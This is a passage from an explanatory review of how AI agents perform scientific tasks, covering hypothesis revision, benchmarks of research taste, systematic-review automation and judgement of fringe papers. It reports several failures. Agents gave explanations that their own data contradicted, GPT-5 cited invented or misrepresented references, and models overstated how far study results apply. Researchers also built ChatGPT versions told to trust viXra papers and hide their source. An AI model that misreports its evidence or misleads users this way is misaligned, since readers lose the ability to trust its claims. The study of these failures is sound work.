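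### Whether a better scaffold would help

In a statistical model of the results, the choice of scaffold accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation, while the language models' reasoning ability, measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4%. Ríos-García and colleagues infer that better scaffolds, which many developers hope will improve agents, can't repair the agents' reasoning and that developers will have to train models differently. However, they compared only two simple scaffolds, and neither required an agent to do anything about its hypotheses.

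In another test, agents received the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps were enough to improve their results when training a prediction program. On the harder tasks of identifying ions, identifying molecules and planning syntheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole run. The results don't show whether agents would do better if the scaffold made them weigh their evidence.

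Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a scaffold that requires an agent to register each hypothesis with a probability, which it can change only by attaching evidence that passes a check. The agent can call a hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below. They used GPT-5.5 and asked it which crystal structures a given simulation method favours for families of compounds, and why.

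With an ordinary planning scaffold, the agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and never explicitly updated a belief. With the new scaffold, when it gathered evidence, its next step was to update a belief 78% of the time. In one run, the agent assigned a probability of 0.5 to an electronic mechanism that a textbook might suggest, lowered it to 0.14 after testing the mechanism, and considered other explanations.

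So a scaffold can at least appear to produce the missing behaviour. The results don't show whether the agent's conclusions were any better, because the questions had no answer key and each condition had only three runs. The agent may also have been less critical of hypotheses it already favoured, since every hypothesis it first rated above 0.7 ended up supported.

### How people test hypotheses

No human chemists attempted the eight kinds of task, so we don't know how often their notes would show an ignored result or an untested idea. People do have similar failings. In an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960, people saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triples. Many guessed that the rule was even numbers going up by two and proposed triples like 8, 10, 12, which also fitted the actual rule, any three increasing numbers.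 To find out that their guess was too narrow, they had to propose a triple that broke it, such as 1, 2, 3.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) gave twelve models 100 games of this kind, with categories in place of numbers. A model might see a bat, a seabird and a tarsier and guess that the rule is "vertebrates" when it is "animals". Proposing three insects would show that the rule is wider, but proposing a dog, a trout and a frog would not, because they fit both rules.

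Models without extended reasoning used 66 to 82% of their proposals to try to confirm their current guess, and the best of them solved 41% of the games. GPT-5.2-Chat used only 27% of its proposals this way and solved 75%. Across the models, trying to refute their own guesses correlated strongly with success. These results support one claim by Ríos-García and colleagues, that how an agent treats its hypotheses affects whether it gets the right answer. They also suggest that the problem shrinks as models improve.

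GPT-OSS-120B, which appears in both studies, came second in the guessing games, with 68%, but had the lowest rate of revision in the laboratory tasks. One reason may be that 41% of its laboratory traces contained badly formatted responses, such as broken tool calls. Some of what looks like poor scientific reasoning may therefore be difficulty using the scaffold.

### A correct result with the wrong explanation

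An agent can also run a sound experiment, get a result that holds up, and explain it wrongly. Eulig (2026), in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for this in a particle physics problem. The agent had a simulation of a light detector in ice, where passing charged particles give off flashes of light. It had to find a way to tell muons from electrons by when the light arrives.

A muon travels in a straight line and gives off light at a fixed angle. One short stretch of its path points light straight at the detector, so many of the photons arrive almost together at the start. An electron breaks up into a shower of particles whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. One good measure is therefore the early fraction:

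early fraction = photons that arrive within a time *W* of the first one / all photons

The early fraction is about 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons when *W* is 1 nanosecond and the particle passes 10 metres away. The spread of arrival times, a more obvious measure, hardly differs between the two particles at that distance.

Eulig ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the problem 20 times, with four prompts. A run counted as having a wrong explanation if its result held up at the distances the agent relied on, but the explanation contradicted the agent's own data or claimed more than the data supported.

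| What the prompt contained | Runs | Runs that chose the early fraction | Runs with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| The question and a five-step procedure, including a step for challenging the conclusions | 5 | 1, with too long a time *W* | 0 |
| The early fraction and the physics behind it | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A partly misleading hint | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The agent used the right measure every time the prompt supplied it, but never found it when the prompt gave only the question. In all five runs with the misleading hint that electrons have the higher early fraction, the agent rejected the hint because the data showed the opposite. In two of those runs, it also devised other timing measures that worked. But in one of the five, it then defended a measure of its own choosing with claims that its own tables contradicted, so an agent that questions what it is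 told may still not question its own ideas.

The three wrong explanations in the first row all involve the same mistake. Each agent counted the photons in the first 20 to 25% of an event's duration instead of in a fixed time. At 10 metres this separated the particles well, with values of 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents explained that an electron's compact shower produces a sharper burst of early light, but muons have the sharper burst. The measure worked because it depended indirectly on the number of photons. Electron events contain about eight times as many, so they are more likely to include a few very late ones, which make the event longer. If most of the photons arrive within 10 nanoseconds and one arrives after 100, the first quarter of the event lasts 25 nanoseconds and contains nearly all of them.

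Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each tried the four prompts once, and three of these eight runs had wrong explanations, bringing the total to seven. The five-step procedure didn't help them. Both gave wrong explanations when they followed it, whereas Claude had avoided wrong explanations, mostly by giving up on arrival times and openly counting photons. Given the same prompt, Flash and Pro reached opposite rules, each with a plausible-sounding reason. Flash argued from the physics of showers that electrons' light is always more spread out, and Pro argued from the angle of the light that muons' light is.

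### Checking an explanation under new conditions

An explanation usually implies something about conditions that nobody has tried yet. Eulig uses this in what he calls a regime-shift check:

1. Find the agent's explanation of why its measure works.
2. Work out what the explanation predicts at a nearby setting that the agent didn't use to support it, such as another distance. The prediction has to have a direction, for example that muons' light will be more spread out than electrons'.
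3. Look up the data for that setting, or run the simulation once more.
4. If the prediction fails, have a person review the explanation before anyone relies on it.

The check exposed four of the seven wrong explanations, and the agents already had the data that refuted them.

| Run | What the agent claimed | What its own data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, misleading hint | The muon's path spreads its light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds | 6.7 nanoseconds at 10 metres, against 6.5 for electrons |
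| Gemini 2.5 Flash, five steps | Electrons' light is more spread out at every distance | Muons' light was more spread out at 20 and 25 metres |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, five steps | Muons' light is more spread out | Electrons' light was more spread out at 10 metres |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, misleading hint | Muons' light is more spread out | Electrons' light was more spread out at 25 metres |

The other three runs had counted photons in the first part of each event. To show that their explanations were wrong, Eulig calculated the early fraction from the same data and found that it was higher for muons. This check works only when someone already knows the right measure, so it can't help with a real discovery. He also designed both checks after deciding which explanations were wrong, so catching all seven is weak evidence of how many they would catch in new runs.

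The check can raise false alarms too. Each simulation had only 50 events, and the spread of arrival times varies a lot between simulations of that size. At 25 metres, muons' light is on average more spread out, as the agent in the last row claimed, but the order was reversed in 5 of 26 simulations. That agent's data happened to show the reversed order, but it still deserves criticism because it noticed the reversal and called its measure robust without finding out why. The check needs enough simulated events to tell a failed prediction from chance. Passing it doesn't prove that an explanation is right, because a wrong one may happen to predict correctly.

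For some purposes a wrong explanation is harmless. If a detector will only ever record particles at 10 metres with the same energy, the agents' roundabout measure will sort them well, and Eulig accepts that testing results is enough in such cases. But a wrong explanation can mislead someone who uses it to predict what will happen under other conditions. A physicist who believed that electrons have the sharper burst would expect the measure to work as long as the burst was visible, and so would not expect it to fail when the two kinds of event contain similar numbers of photons. At 25 metres, where both contain about four, the two averages are equal at 0.51. The physicist would also be likely to overlook a new effect, because they would have the wrong idea of what normal events look like.

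Eulig's study is the best evidence so far for the moderate critic's view that understanding matters for knowing when a method will stop working. In Barman and colleagues' terms, the agents could answer what-questions about their data but got the why-question wrong, and with it the what-if questions. The study is small, though, and covers one problem with models from 2025 and early 2026. Eulig alone judged which explanations were wrong, and he claims only that this kind of failure exists, not that it is common.

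### Whether traces record the reasoning

Both studies judge agents by what they wrote, which may not reflect how they reached their answers. In Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati compares this to a fitness trainer telling a client over the phone to do ten crunches. The client makes straining noises and says the crunches are done, and the trainer has no way of knowing whether they were. A model could likewise produce text that resembles reasoning without reasoning. Kambhampati points out that a model can write correct steps and give a wrong answer, or the reverse, and that models trained on nonsensical steps can still learn to give right answers.

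If he is right, the graphs describe only what the agents wrote. An agent might use a result without mentioning it, and the graph would show the result as ignored. Likewise, a good trace, such as a well-kept register of hypotheses like the one Takahara and Mizoguchi designed, wouldn't prove that the agent's conclusion depended on its evidence.

One experiment suggests that the text at least affects the outcome. When Ríos-García and colleagues started agents with most of the steps from a failed run, success on identifying ions and molecules dropped to 12% or less, apparently because the agents built on those steps. But the program also repeated the failed run's experiments, which may have used up much of the sample, so the text may not explain the whole drop. A cleaner test would change only one result in the trace. If reversing a decisive result didn't change the agent's conclusion, the agent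 hadn't used that result, even if its explanation said it had.

Some of the findings hold even if the traces don't reflect the agents' reasoning at all. The agent that submitted a molecule after noting that it didn't fit the spectrum gave a wrong answer, and Eulig's agents put false explanations in their final reports. Those explanations would mislead a reader whether they came from the agents' reasoning or were made up afterwards.

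### Experiments with a score to aim for

None of the models in these two studies is current. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested newer ones on machine learning research, and the best of them chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. In each of eight tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model, the tested model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate agent wrote and ran the code. This separates skill in designing experiments from skill in programming.

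Twenty-four researchers, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, did the same tasks with the same coding agent and the same limit of 40 hours on one processor. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt at each task as the standard and calculated

efficiency = computing time the expert needed to reach a score / computing time the model needed to reach it

If an expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the model's efficiency is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, scored 0.07.

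The models did this without some of the habits of a careful experimenter. In the strongest human attempts, people began by repeating one experiment to see how much the score varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, the other recent model whose transcripts the researchers describe, rarely repeated an experiment, which risks mistaking chance for improvement. If chance alone moves a score up or down by about a point, and an agent tries 20 changes that do nothing, the best of them will seem to help by nearly two points. In *TasteVal* such a mistake wastes some computing time, and a final test on unseen data measures how well the model's solution performs, but in a published paper the mistake would be a false finding.

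The models did much worse when they didn't know how they would be scored. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and told the models only that their work would be scored. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The human experts always knew the scoring method, so we don't know whether hiding it would have lowered their efficiency as much.

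In one part of the study, models read descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the results of earlier ones in the same series, and predicted each experiment's score. The simplest guess is that the score will stay the same as in the last experiment, and random variation limits how accurate any prediction can be. The best models' accuracy is about halfway between that of the simplest guess and this limit. Predicting the effect of a change means answering a what-if question, so this is some evidence of scientific understanding in a field familiar to models. However, a model could still predict a score correctly for the wrong reason, as Eulig's agents show.

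Of 540 solutions that models submitted, none contained a component that was new to the research literature. None of the human experts' solutions did either, so these tasks don't show a difference in originality between models and experts.

### Judging which research is worth doing

In *TasteVal*, the researchers set the problem. Choosing a problem is harder to test, because nobody can say for certain which choice was right. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used the opinions of experienced researchers as the standard. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers scored them. Models then had to pick which of two proposals a researcher had scored higher. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right on 60% of 92 pairs, and most of the others did about as well as guessing. The estimate for people is 77%.

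That estimate is somewhat uncertain. For many pairs, no second researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues compared scores from different people. On the 50 pairs that allowed a direct comparison, people agreed 83% of the time. The models' figures have a margin of error of about 10 points.

People agreed this often only because of how the pairs were chosen. When Baig and colleagues first collected opinions, other researchers agreed with a given preference 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% once researchers had discussed the proposals in pairs and said they were strongly confident. It rose further when the two scores had to differ by at least two points out of five. So the test covers the clearest cases, and for an ordinary pair of proposals there may be no agreed answer to test a model against.

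Some of the models' errors had little to do with the quality of the research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points.

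A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had made a serious effort. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussions, and the models wrote little and couldn't search the web. The objection has some merit, since Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on each pair, and none of these judgements involved the weeks of thought that a scientist may give to deciding what to work on.

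*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals written by agents with what researchers in four areas of computing later studied. The agents were fairly good at identifying where a field was heading but worse at turning those directions into the concrete approaches that researchers pursued. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from agents also rated the agents' proposals lower than the others. The gap was smallest for presentation and largest for how likely the work was to succeed, so a funder who judged proposals by how well they read would overrate the agents' proposals.

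Both benchmarks mainly measure agreement with people, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks when it disagreed with them. In *IdeaTaste*, experts gave the lowest ratings to the ideas that no human paper shared, which is evidence against the model having better judgement, but those ratings are opinions too. To find out whose judgement is better, someone would have to carry out both proposals in each pair and compare the results.

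## Summarising and weighing published research

Scientists also use models to read published research. Suppose a trial finds that a drug lowered blood pressure by 6 points over 12 weeks in 200 men in their sixties. To use this result, a reader has to extract the right number from the paper and state how widely it applies, since it may not hold for women or after a year. She also has to decide how much confidence the result deserves, which could be very little if a third of the men dropped out. Anyone can check the number against the paper, and a careful reader can check the stated scope against the paper's description of who was studied and for how long, but no document gives the right level of confidence to check her judgment against.

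### Screening studies and extracting data

In a systematic review, reviewers try to find every study that answers a question and combine the results. They search databases, screen what they find against criteria set in advance, and extract data from the studies that qualify. Sensitivity is the share of eligible studies that a screener keeps, and specificity is the share of ineligible ones that the screener rejects.

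*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* compares a workflow called otto-SR with graduate-level researchers. According to the UBC Wiki, otto-SR used GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extraction, both now old models.

| Measure | Material | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening sensitivity | 32,357 citations from 5 reviews | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening specificity | The same | 97.9% | 98.1% |
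| Extraction accuracy | 4,495 data points from 495 studies | 93.1% | 79.7% |

At these rates, if a search returned 5,000 citations and 50 were eligible, otto-SR would keep about 48 of the eligible ones and the human reviewers about 41. Each would also keep roughly 100 ineligible citations, which someone would have to remove later.

The answer key for screening was the original reviewers' decisions, which may contain mistakes. When otto-SR reproduced and updated 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of health research, it found 114 eligible studies, compared with the original reviewers' 64. Some of the extra studies may have appeared after the original searches, but the reviewers may have overlooked others. After two people had verified the output, the pooled results became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one.

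The UBC Wiki describes the otto-SR paper as the company's own. According to the trade publication Knowledgespeak, Cochrane has noted that many evaluations in this field come from the tools' developers. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues add in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* that such studies rarely report verifiable safeguards. Cochrane lets its authors use AI if they can show that it won't compromise a review's rigour. It is running its own study of two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, and planned to have results in late 2026.

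*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic test, run within six ongoing reviews. Claude models extracted data and a person verified it, while other people extracted the same 9,341 items without AI. The AI-assisted entries were 91.0% accurate, compared with 89.0% for the others, and the rates of major errors were 2.5% and 2.7% respectively. AI assistance saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Because a person checked everything the models extracted, the result doesn't show how they would perform alone.

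The two sets of entries differed on 23% of the items. Errors can account for at most 20% of the items, since 9% of one set and 11% of the other were wrong. In the remaining cases both entries must have been acceptable, so even copying data out of a paper leaves some room for judgement.

Performance varies with the model and its instructions, and other systems have done much worse. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tested 515 prompts with Llama and Mistral models. On average, the models kept 84% of eligible studies but rejected only 37% of ineligible ones. Larger models did better overall, as did prompts that included the review's selection criteria.

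A screener can also raise its sensitivity by keeping more papers. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, which covers a two-year research programme, reports a sensitivity of at least 99% for screening full texts. But the researchers had tuned the system to avoid missing eligible papers, so its specificity was 6 to 22%. At a specificity of 10%, people would have to read 90 of every 100 ineligible papers.

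Average accuracy doesn't show which items a model gets wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, data extraction was 92% accurate overall. It was perfect for participants' heights and weights but only 57.6% accurate for the time between their Covid-19 infection and joining the study. A height is usually a number in a table, but a reader may have to work out the time since infection from several statements. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, on health economics, reports 73% accuracy overall, and a quarter of the extracted costs were wrong.

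### What a missed study does to the pooled result

Reviewers often combine trials by giving each a weight that reflects its precision:

pooled effect = Σ *wᵢyᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*, where *wᵢ* = 1/(standard error)²

Here *yᵢ* is the effect in trial *i*, and the formula assumes that every trial estimates the same true effect. Suppose trials A, B and C are small and find that a drug lowers blood pressure by 4, 3 and 2 points, each with a standard error of 2. Trial D is larger and finds no reduction, with a standard error of 1. The small trials get a weight of 0.25 each and trial D gets 1, more than the other three together.

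| Trials in the review | Pooled reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 1.3 points | −0.2 to 2.8 |
| C missing | 1.2 points | −0.4 to 2.8 |
| D missing | 3.0 points | 0.7 to 5.3 |

Suppose four studies, A to D, belong in a review. A screener that misses only C and one that misses only D both have a sensitivity of 75%. Missing C hardly affects the review's conclusion, but missing D changes it from an uncertain result to a significant benefit.

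A reviewer therefore needs to know which studies a model tends to miss. In the two-year programme, models extracted less complete data from studies with non-significant findings. If this is a general tendency, pooled effects will be too large even when every number the model extracts is correct.

People's omissions seem to do less damage. Hamilton and colleagues repeated the steps of published reviews and didn't always get the same results, but the differences seldom changed the pooled estimates meaningfully. This is reassuring about scattered omissions, though we can't infer much from it about a model whose omissions all favour the same conclusion.

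### How far a result reaches

A summary can get every number right and still make a result sound more general than it is. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles from leading journals. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did at least one of these things:

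- It applied a result to a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective". Linguists call such sentences generics.
- It put a result in the present tense.
- It recommended an action.

Peters and Chin-Yee counted a summary as overgeneralised if it contained such a conclusion and the original didn't. They did not check whether the conclusion was true.

| | Original conclusion | Summary |
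|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Dulaglutide, 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | Dulaglutide |
| Compared with | Placebo | Nothing |
| Period | 26 weeks | None given |
| Result | Better control of blood sugar, no effect on body mass index | "Effective and safe" for controlling blood sugar |

The next table shows the share of 100 medical abstracts that each of the newer models overgeneralised, first when asked only for a summary and then when also told not to introduce inaccuracies.

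| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Asking for accuracy made summaries more likely to overgeneralise for every model tested with and without the request, except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant then think of one. Alternatively, the request may have produced longer summaries, which have more chances to contain at least one generalised sentence. The published regression doesn't control for length.

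The comparison with people used expert summaries of the 100 articles, taken from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries were significantly broader than the articles, while the experts' were not. The paper describes the models' summaries as nearly five times more likely than the experts' to contain a generalised conclusion. That figure is an odds ratio of 4.85, and reading an odds ratio this way exaggerates the difference when an outcome is common. For example, the odds ratio between LLaMA 3.3's summaries and the abstracts was 39, but the share that generalised was only about four and a half times higher, at 89% compared with 20%. The comparison with experts covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and left out Claude, which had stayed closest to the abstracts.

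The measure depends heavily on grammar. Generics are in the present tense by definition, so nearly any generalised conclusion also counts as a present-tense one. For the four older models, the published number of overgeneralisations under every prompt equals the number of summaries that moved from the past tense to the present. Changing "surgery was associated with less cancer" to "is associated" makes the claim slightly broader, but top medical journals favour the past tense partly by convention, and the change would mislead few doctors. The published rates don't separate changes like this from those like the dulaglutide summary, which could mislead many doctors.

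A critic might conclude that the models don't understand why the limits of a trial matter. Peters and Chin-Yee think training may be the cause, because people who rate a model's answers may prefer confident and widely applicable ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) gives the critic some support. It found that two leading models interpreted generics more broadly than scientists may intend. That would be a gap in functional understanding, though the study found that laypeople also interpret generics differently from scientists. The problem also depends on a model's temperature setting. At 0, which removes most of the randomness from the model's choice of words, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7.

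Nobody seems to have repeated this test on current models. The nearest recent evidence is *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), which compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Crowd workers rated the human summaries higher for faithfulness and informativeness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale, but found those of GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent. A reader who judges a summary by how well it reads may therefore choose the less faithful one.

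People's summaries of scientific papers for the general public scored below the models' average when Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues checked claims only against the source document. They scored better when the check allowed outside knowledge, because people had added true background that wasn't in the paper. Checking only against the source would therefore count a helpful explanation as an error.

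### Overstated evidence and faulty references

Models can also misjudge how strong a body of evidence is. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* gives the example of GPT-5 answering whether an operation to fix the shoulder blade helps people with muscular dystrophy use their arms. GPT-5 acknowledged that no randomised trials existed, but answered "yes" when the right answer was "no evidence". It also sometimes confused "no evidence" with "no benefit", a difference that would matter to a patient deciding on surgery. At other times it weighed mixed findings much as a systematic reviewer would, so it could evidently make the distinction but applied it inconsistently.

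References are supposed to let a reader check a model's claims. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 did at least as well as senior trainees on an orthopaedic exam, but a third of its references were invented or misrepresented their source. This happened even when the answer was correct and the reasoning otherwise sound. If faulty references were spread randomly across answers, an answer with three references would have about a 30% chance of having no faulty ones (0.67³). A reference that misrepresents a real paper is harder to catch than an invented one, because a program can check whether a paper exists, but finding out whether it supports the claim requires reading it.

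### What physicists know about a fringe paper

A reader with a faithful summary and sound references still has to decide whether to believe the paper. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) argues that scientists make this decision using tacit knowledge, which they haven't put into words, and that models lack it.

Their main example is a 2014 study by Collins, a sociologist who spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists. He sent a small group of them a paper in which a university physics professor disputed that the standard detectors, which send laser light through tubes with the air pumped out, can find gravitational waves. One physicist called the paper professionally done, but they chose not to follow it up. They had never heard of the journal or the author, who had little record of achievement. The journal's authors mostly cited each other,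 and the paper read like a typical cranky attack on relativity. Collins added that years of training had taught the physicists which journals to read and which to ignore.

Collins and Thorne's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To judge a new claim, scientists rely on knowledge that they acquire mostly by talking to other specialists.
2. Models learn from written text and take no part in those conversations.
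3. So where a field is new and people have written little about it, models can't tell a promising idea from a fringe one.

The history of one type of laser shows how much a written account can leave out. Scientists who built it from circuit diagrams put the capacitor on the bench because it was heavy, and the laser didn't work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the top electrode. This kept one of the leads short, which was essential, but many of them didn't know that. The explanation was published only later, so a language model trained on everything in print at the time would also have suggested putting the capacitor on the bench.

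### Closed and open problems

Collins doesn't think this rules out discoveries by computers. He distinguishes closed problems, where researchers agree on the methods and what counts as data, from open ones, where they still have to reach agreement. Collins and Thorne call a science hypernormal when nearly all its problems are closed, and give molecular biology as an example. Such a science progresses by solving many set puzzles, and they see no reason machines shouldn't contribute.

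Detecting gravitational waves was still an open problem around 1970, when the physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had done it. Others built their own detectors and found nothing, but their results counted against Weber only if their detectors worked. Physicists couldn't test a detector by checking whether it found gravitational waves, because they disagreed about whether there were any to find. They had to persuade each other which experiments to trust before they had agreed data to analyse.

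A systematic review involves both closed and open problems. Finding and pooling the trials is a closed problem once the reviewers have settled which trials count and how to measure the outcome, and the otto-SR results suggest that models can do much of this work. Deciding whether to trust a trial whose numbers look suspiciously tidy may be an open problem, and no formula for weighting the trials will settle it.

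Collins and Thorne also make the bolder claim that models fail on any kind of question nobody has written about. To test this, they adapted the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks one of three boxes hiding a car and two goats. The host then opens another box to show a goat, and switching to the remaining box doubles the contestant's chance of winning the car. In April 2025 Collins and Thorne asked 20 models what a contestant should do if the game took place after an apocalypse. All 20 recommended switching. Collins and Thorne also analysed answers from ten people, all of whom raised the possibility that a survivor would rather have a goat.

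The contrast is striking, but it leaves out four other human replies, which Collins and Thorne discarded, two of them for giving an answer without an explanation. It was also reasonable for a model to assume that the question meant the usual prize. Later results count against the general claim. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of a set of physics problems that had no published solution, but those problems were closed, so the result doesn't show what a model can do with open ones.

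### Models told to trust fringe papers

For *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) built two customised versions of ChatGPT running GPT-5.1. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, an online archive for work outside the mainstream. One version's papers were about gravitational waves, and the other's were about the fine-structure constant, a number that governs the strength of electromagnetism. They instructed both models to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream physics and not to cite anything that would lead a reader back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each subject, and building the models required no programming.

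Two physicists then marked the answers out of ten. On six questions about gravitational waves, the customised version averaged 1.4 and ordinary ChatGPT averaged 7.9. The customised version described the waves as oscillations of the gravitational field or the quantum vacuum, and denied that they were ripples in spacetime. The results for the fine-structure constant were similar. The answers were fluent and detailed, and the team members who weren't physicists say they couldn't have spotted the errors without help.

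This is good evidence that someone could cheaply build a misleading adviser, but not that models are unable to recognise fringe science, because these models were instructed to believe it. A physicist hired to write a brochure for the same ten papers might produce something just as wrong. ChatGPT without those instructions mostly agreed with the experts.

A smaller test in the same paper gives more evidence about credence. Collins and colleagues told several models that the LIGO observatory had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 spiralling together, and asked them to write up the discovery for a journal. A neutron star can't exceed about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models pointed this out. None mentioned that the signal from such a heavy system would be too low in frequency for LIGO to detect.

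The limit on a neutron star's mass is in textbooks, so a lack of conversation with physicists can't explain why most of the models failed to use it. They could probably have stated it if asked. The request may also have encouraged them to go along with the premise, as requests for a particular result did in the hospital merger experiment. The test would have been more informative if the researchers had also asked the models whether the report was credible.

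### Whether models could acquire the missing judgement

Several of the physicists' reasons for ignoring the fringe paper rest on facts that an agent could check in a citation database, such as what the author has published and whether a journal's contributors mainly cite one another. Collins and Thorne reply that nobody knows where to draw the line, and joke that their own paper might fall on the wrong side of it because it cites Collins so often. They also object that a rule based on what is already prominent would reject every radical idea at the outset. Physicists sometimes consider a wild claim because they respect the person making it, as they did with Weber.

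Other fields have written down much more of their judgement. Medical reviewers use checklists to assess how far a study's design might have biased its results, covering points such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. otto-SR applied three of these checklists to 345 studies. Its agreement with the reference judgements, where 1 is perfect, was 0.98 for randomised trials, 0.95 for observational studies and 0.74 for studies of diagnostic tests. A model can therefore do much of the work of assessing an ordinary trial. But the checklists don't cover whether the trial happened as described, so a reviewer who suspects fraud has to look beyond them.

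Developers could also give models more of specialists' conversations, such as recordings of meetings. Collins and Thorne accept that this is becoming possible but worry about whose conversations the models would learn from. Scientific groups control who takes part, whereas a model trained on all recorded speech would absorb conspiracy theories along with expertise. Even a model trained on the right meetings would lack the general physics training that specialists have before they join these groups. Both difficulties seem practical. A laboratory could choose which meetings to record, and models already learn much general physics from text.

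People outside a field also lack this tacit knowledge. Collins and Thorne acknowledge that even expert scientists may fail to recognise a fringe journal outside their speciality. A chemist who came across the paper that Collins sent out would have to ask a physicist about it. The argument therefore implies that a model is like a well-read outsider, whose opinion is useful on settled questions but weak on new ones. Collins and Thorne asked 18 models whether vaccines cause autism, a question on which the written record is extensive and clear, and all 18 correctly answered no.

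It is also unclear how good the specialists' judgement is. Nobody has measured how often physicists are right to ignore a paper, and two of those Collins asked said unprompted that they might be overlooking a real insight. Researchers could get a partial answer by collecting unorthodox papers from several decades ago, some of which later proved correct, and asking specialists and models which ones deserved a closer look. The models would have to be trained only on text from before the outcomes were known, so that they could not have learned the answers.

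## Interpreting interviews

No later event will settle which reading of an interview was right, though one may settle whether physicists were right to ignore an unorthodox paper. A mother with a history of mental illness might tell an interviewer, "I just get on with it." One researcher might take this as resilience and another as a sign that nobody helps her. Both can cite the same words, and asking the mother may not settle it, because people don't always know why they say things.

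### Thematic analysis and its reflexive form

Thematic analysis is a popular method for finding patterns in such material, especially in health research. In the version that the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke published in 2006, the researcher works through six phases:

1. Read the transcripts until they are familiar.
2. Attach short labels, called codes, to passages that seem significant.
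3. Group the codes into possible themes.
4. Check the themes against the transcripts.
5. Define and name the themes.
6. Write the report, with quotations as evidence.

For example, the codes "hides her illness from the school" and "jokes when the nurse visits" might both go into a theme about keeping up appearances.

Researchers disagree about what makes an interpretation of interviews good. In 1987 Louise Kidder and Michelle Fine distinguished "small q" from "Big Q" qualitative research. Small q researchers follow a set procedure and may have two people code the same transcripts to check whether their codes match. Big Q researchers choose methods that fit their own values and view of what knowledge is. Reflexive thematic analysis, which Braun and Clarke developed later, belongs to Big Q.

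A reflexive researcher's own position is part of the method. Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*, explain that it includes the researcher's identity, experiences and relationship to participants. It affects what the researcher notices and what participants say. For example, someone who grew up poor may talk more freely about debt to an interviewer who did too. Cotter and her colleagues teach at universities and sometimes interview students, so they ask themselves how their position might affect the students' answers and their own reading of them. They account for their biases in print instead of trying to remove them, so that readers can judge how far to trust the findings and where else they might apply.

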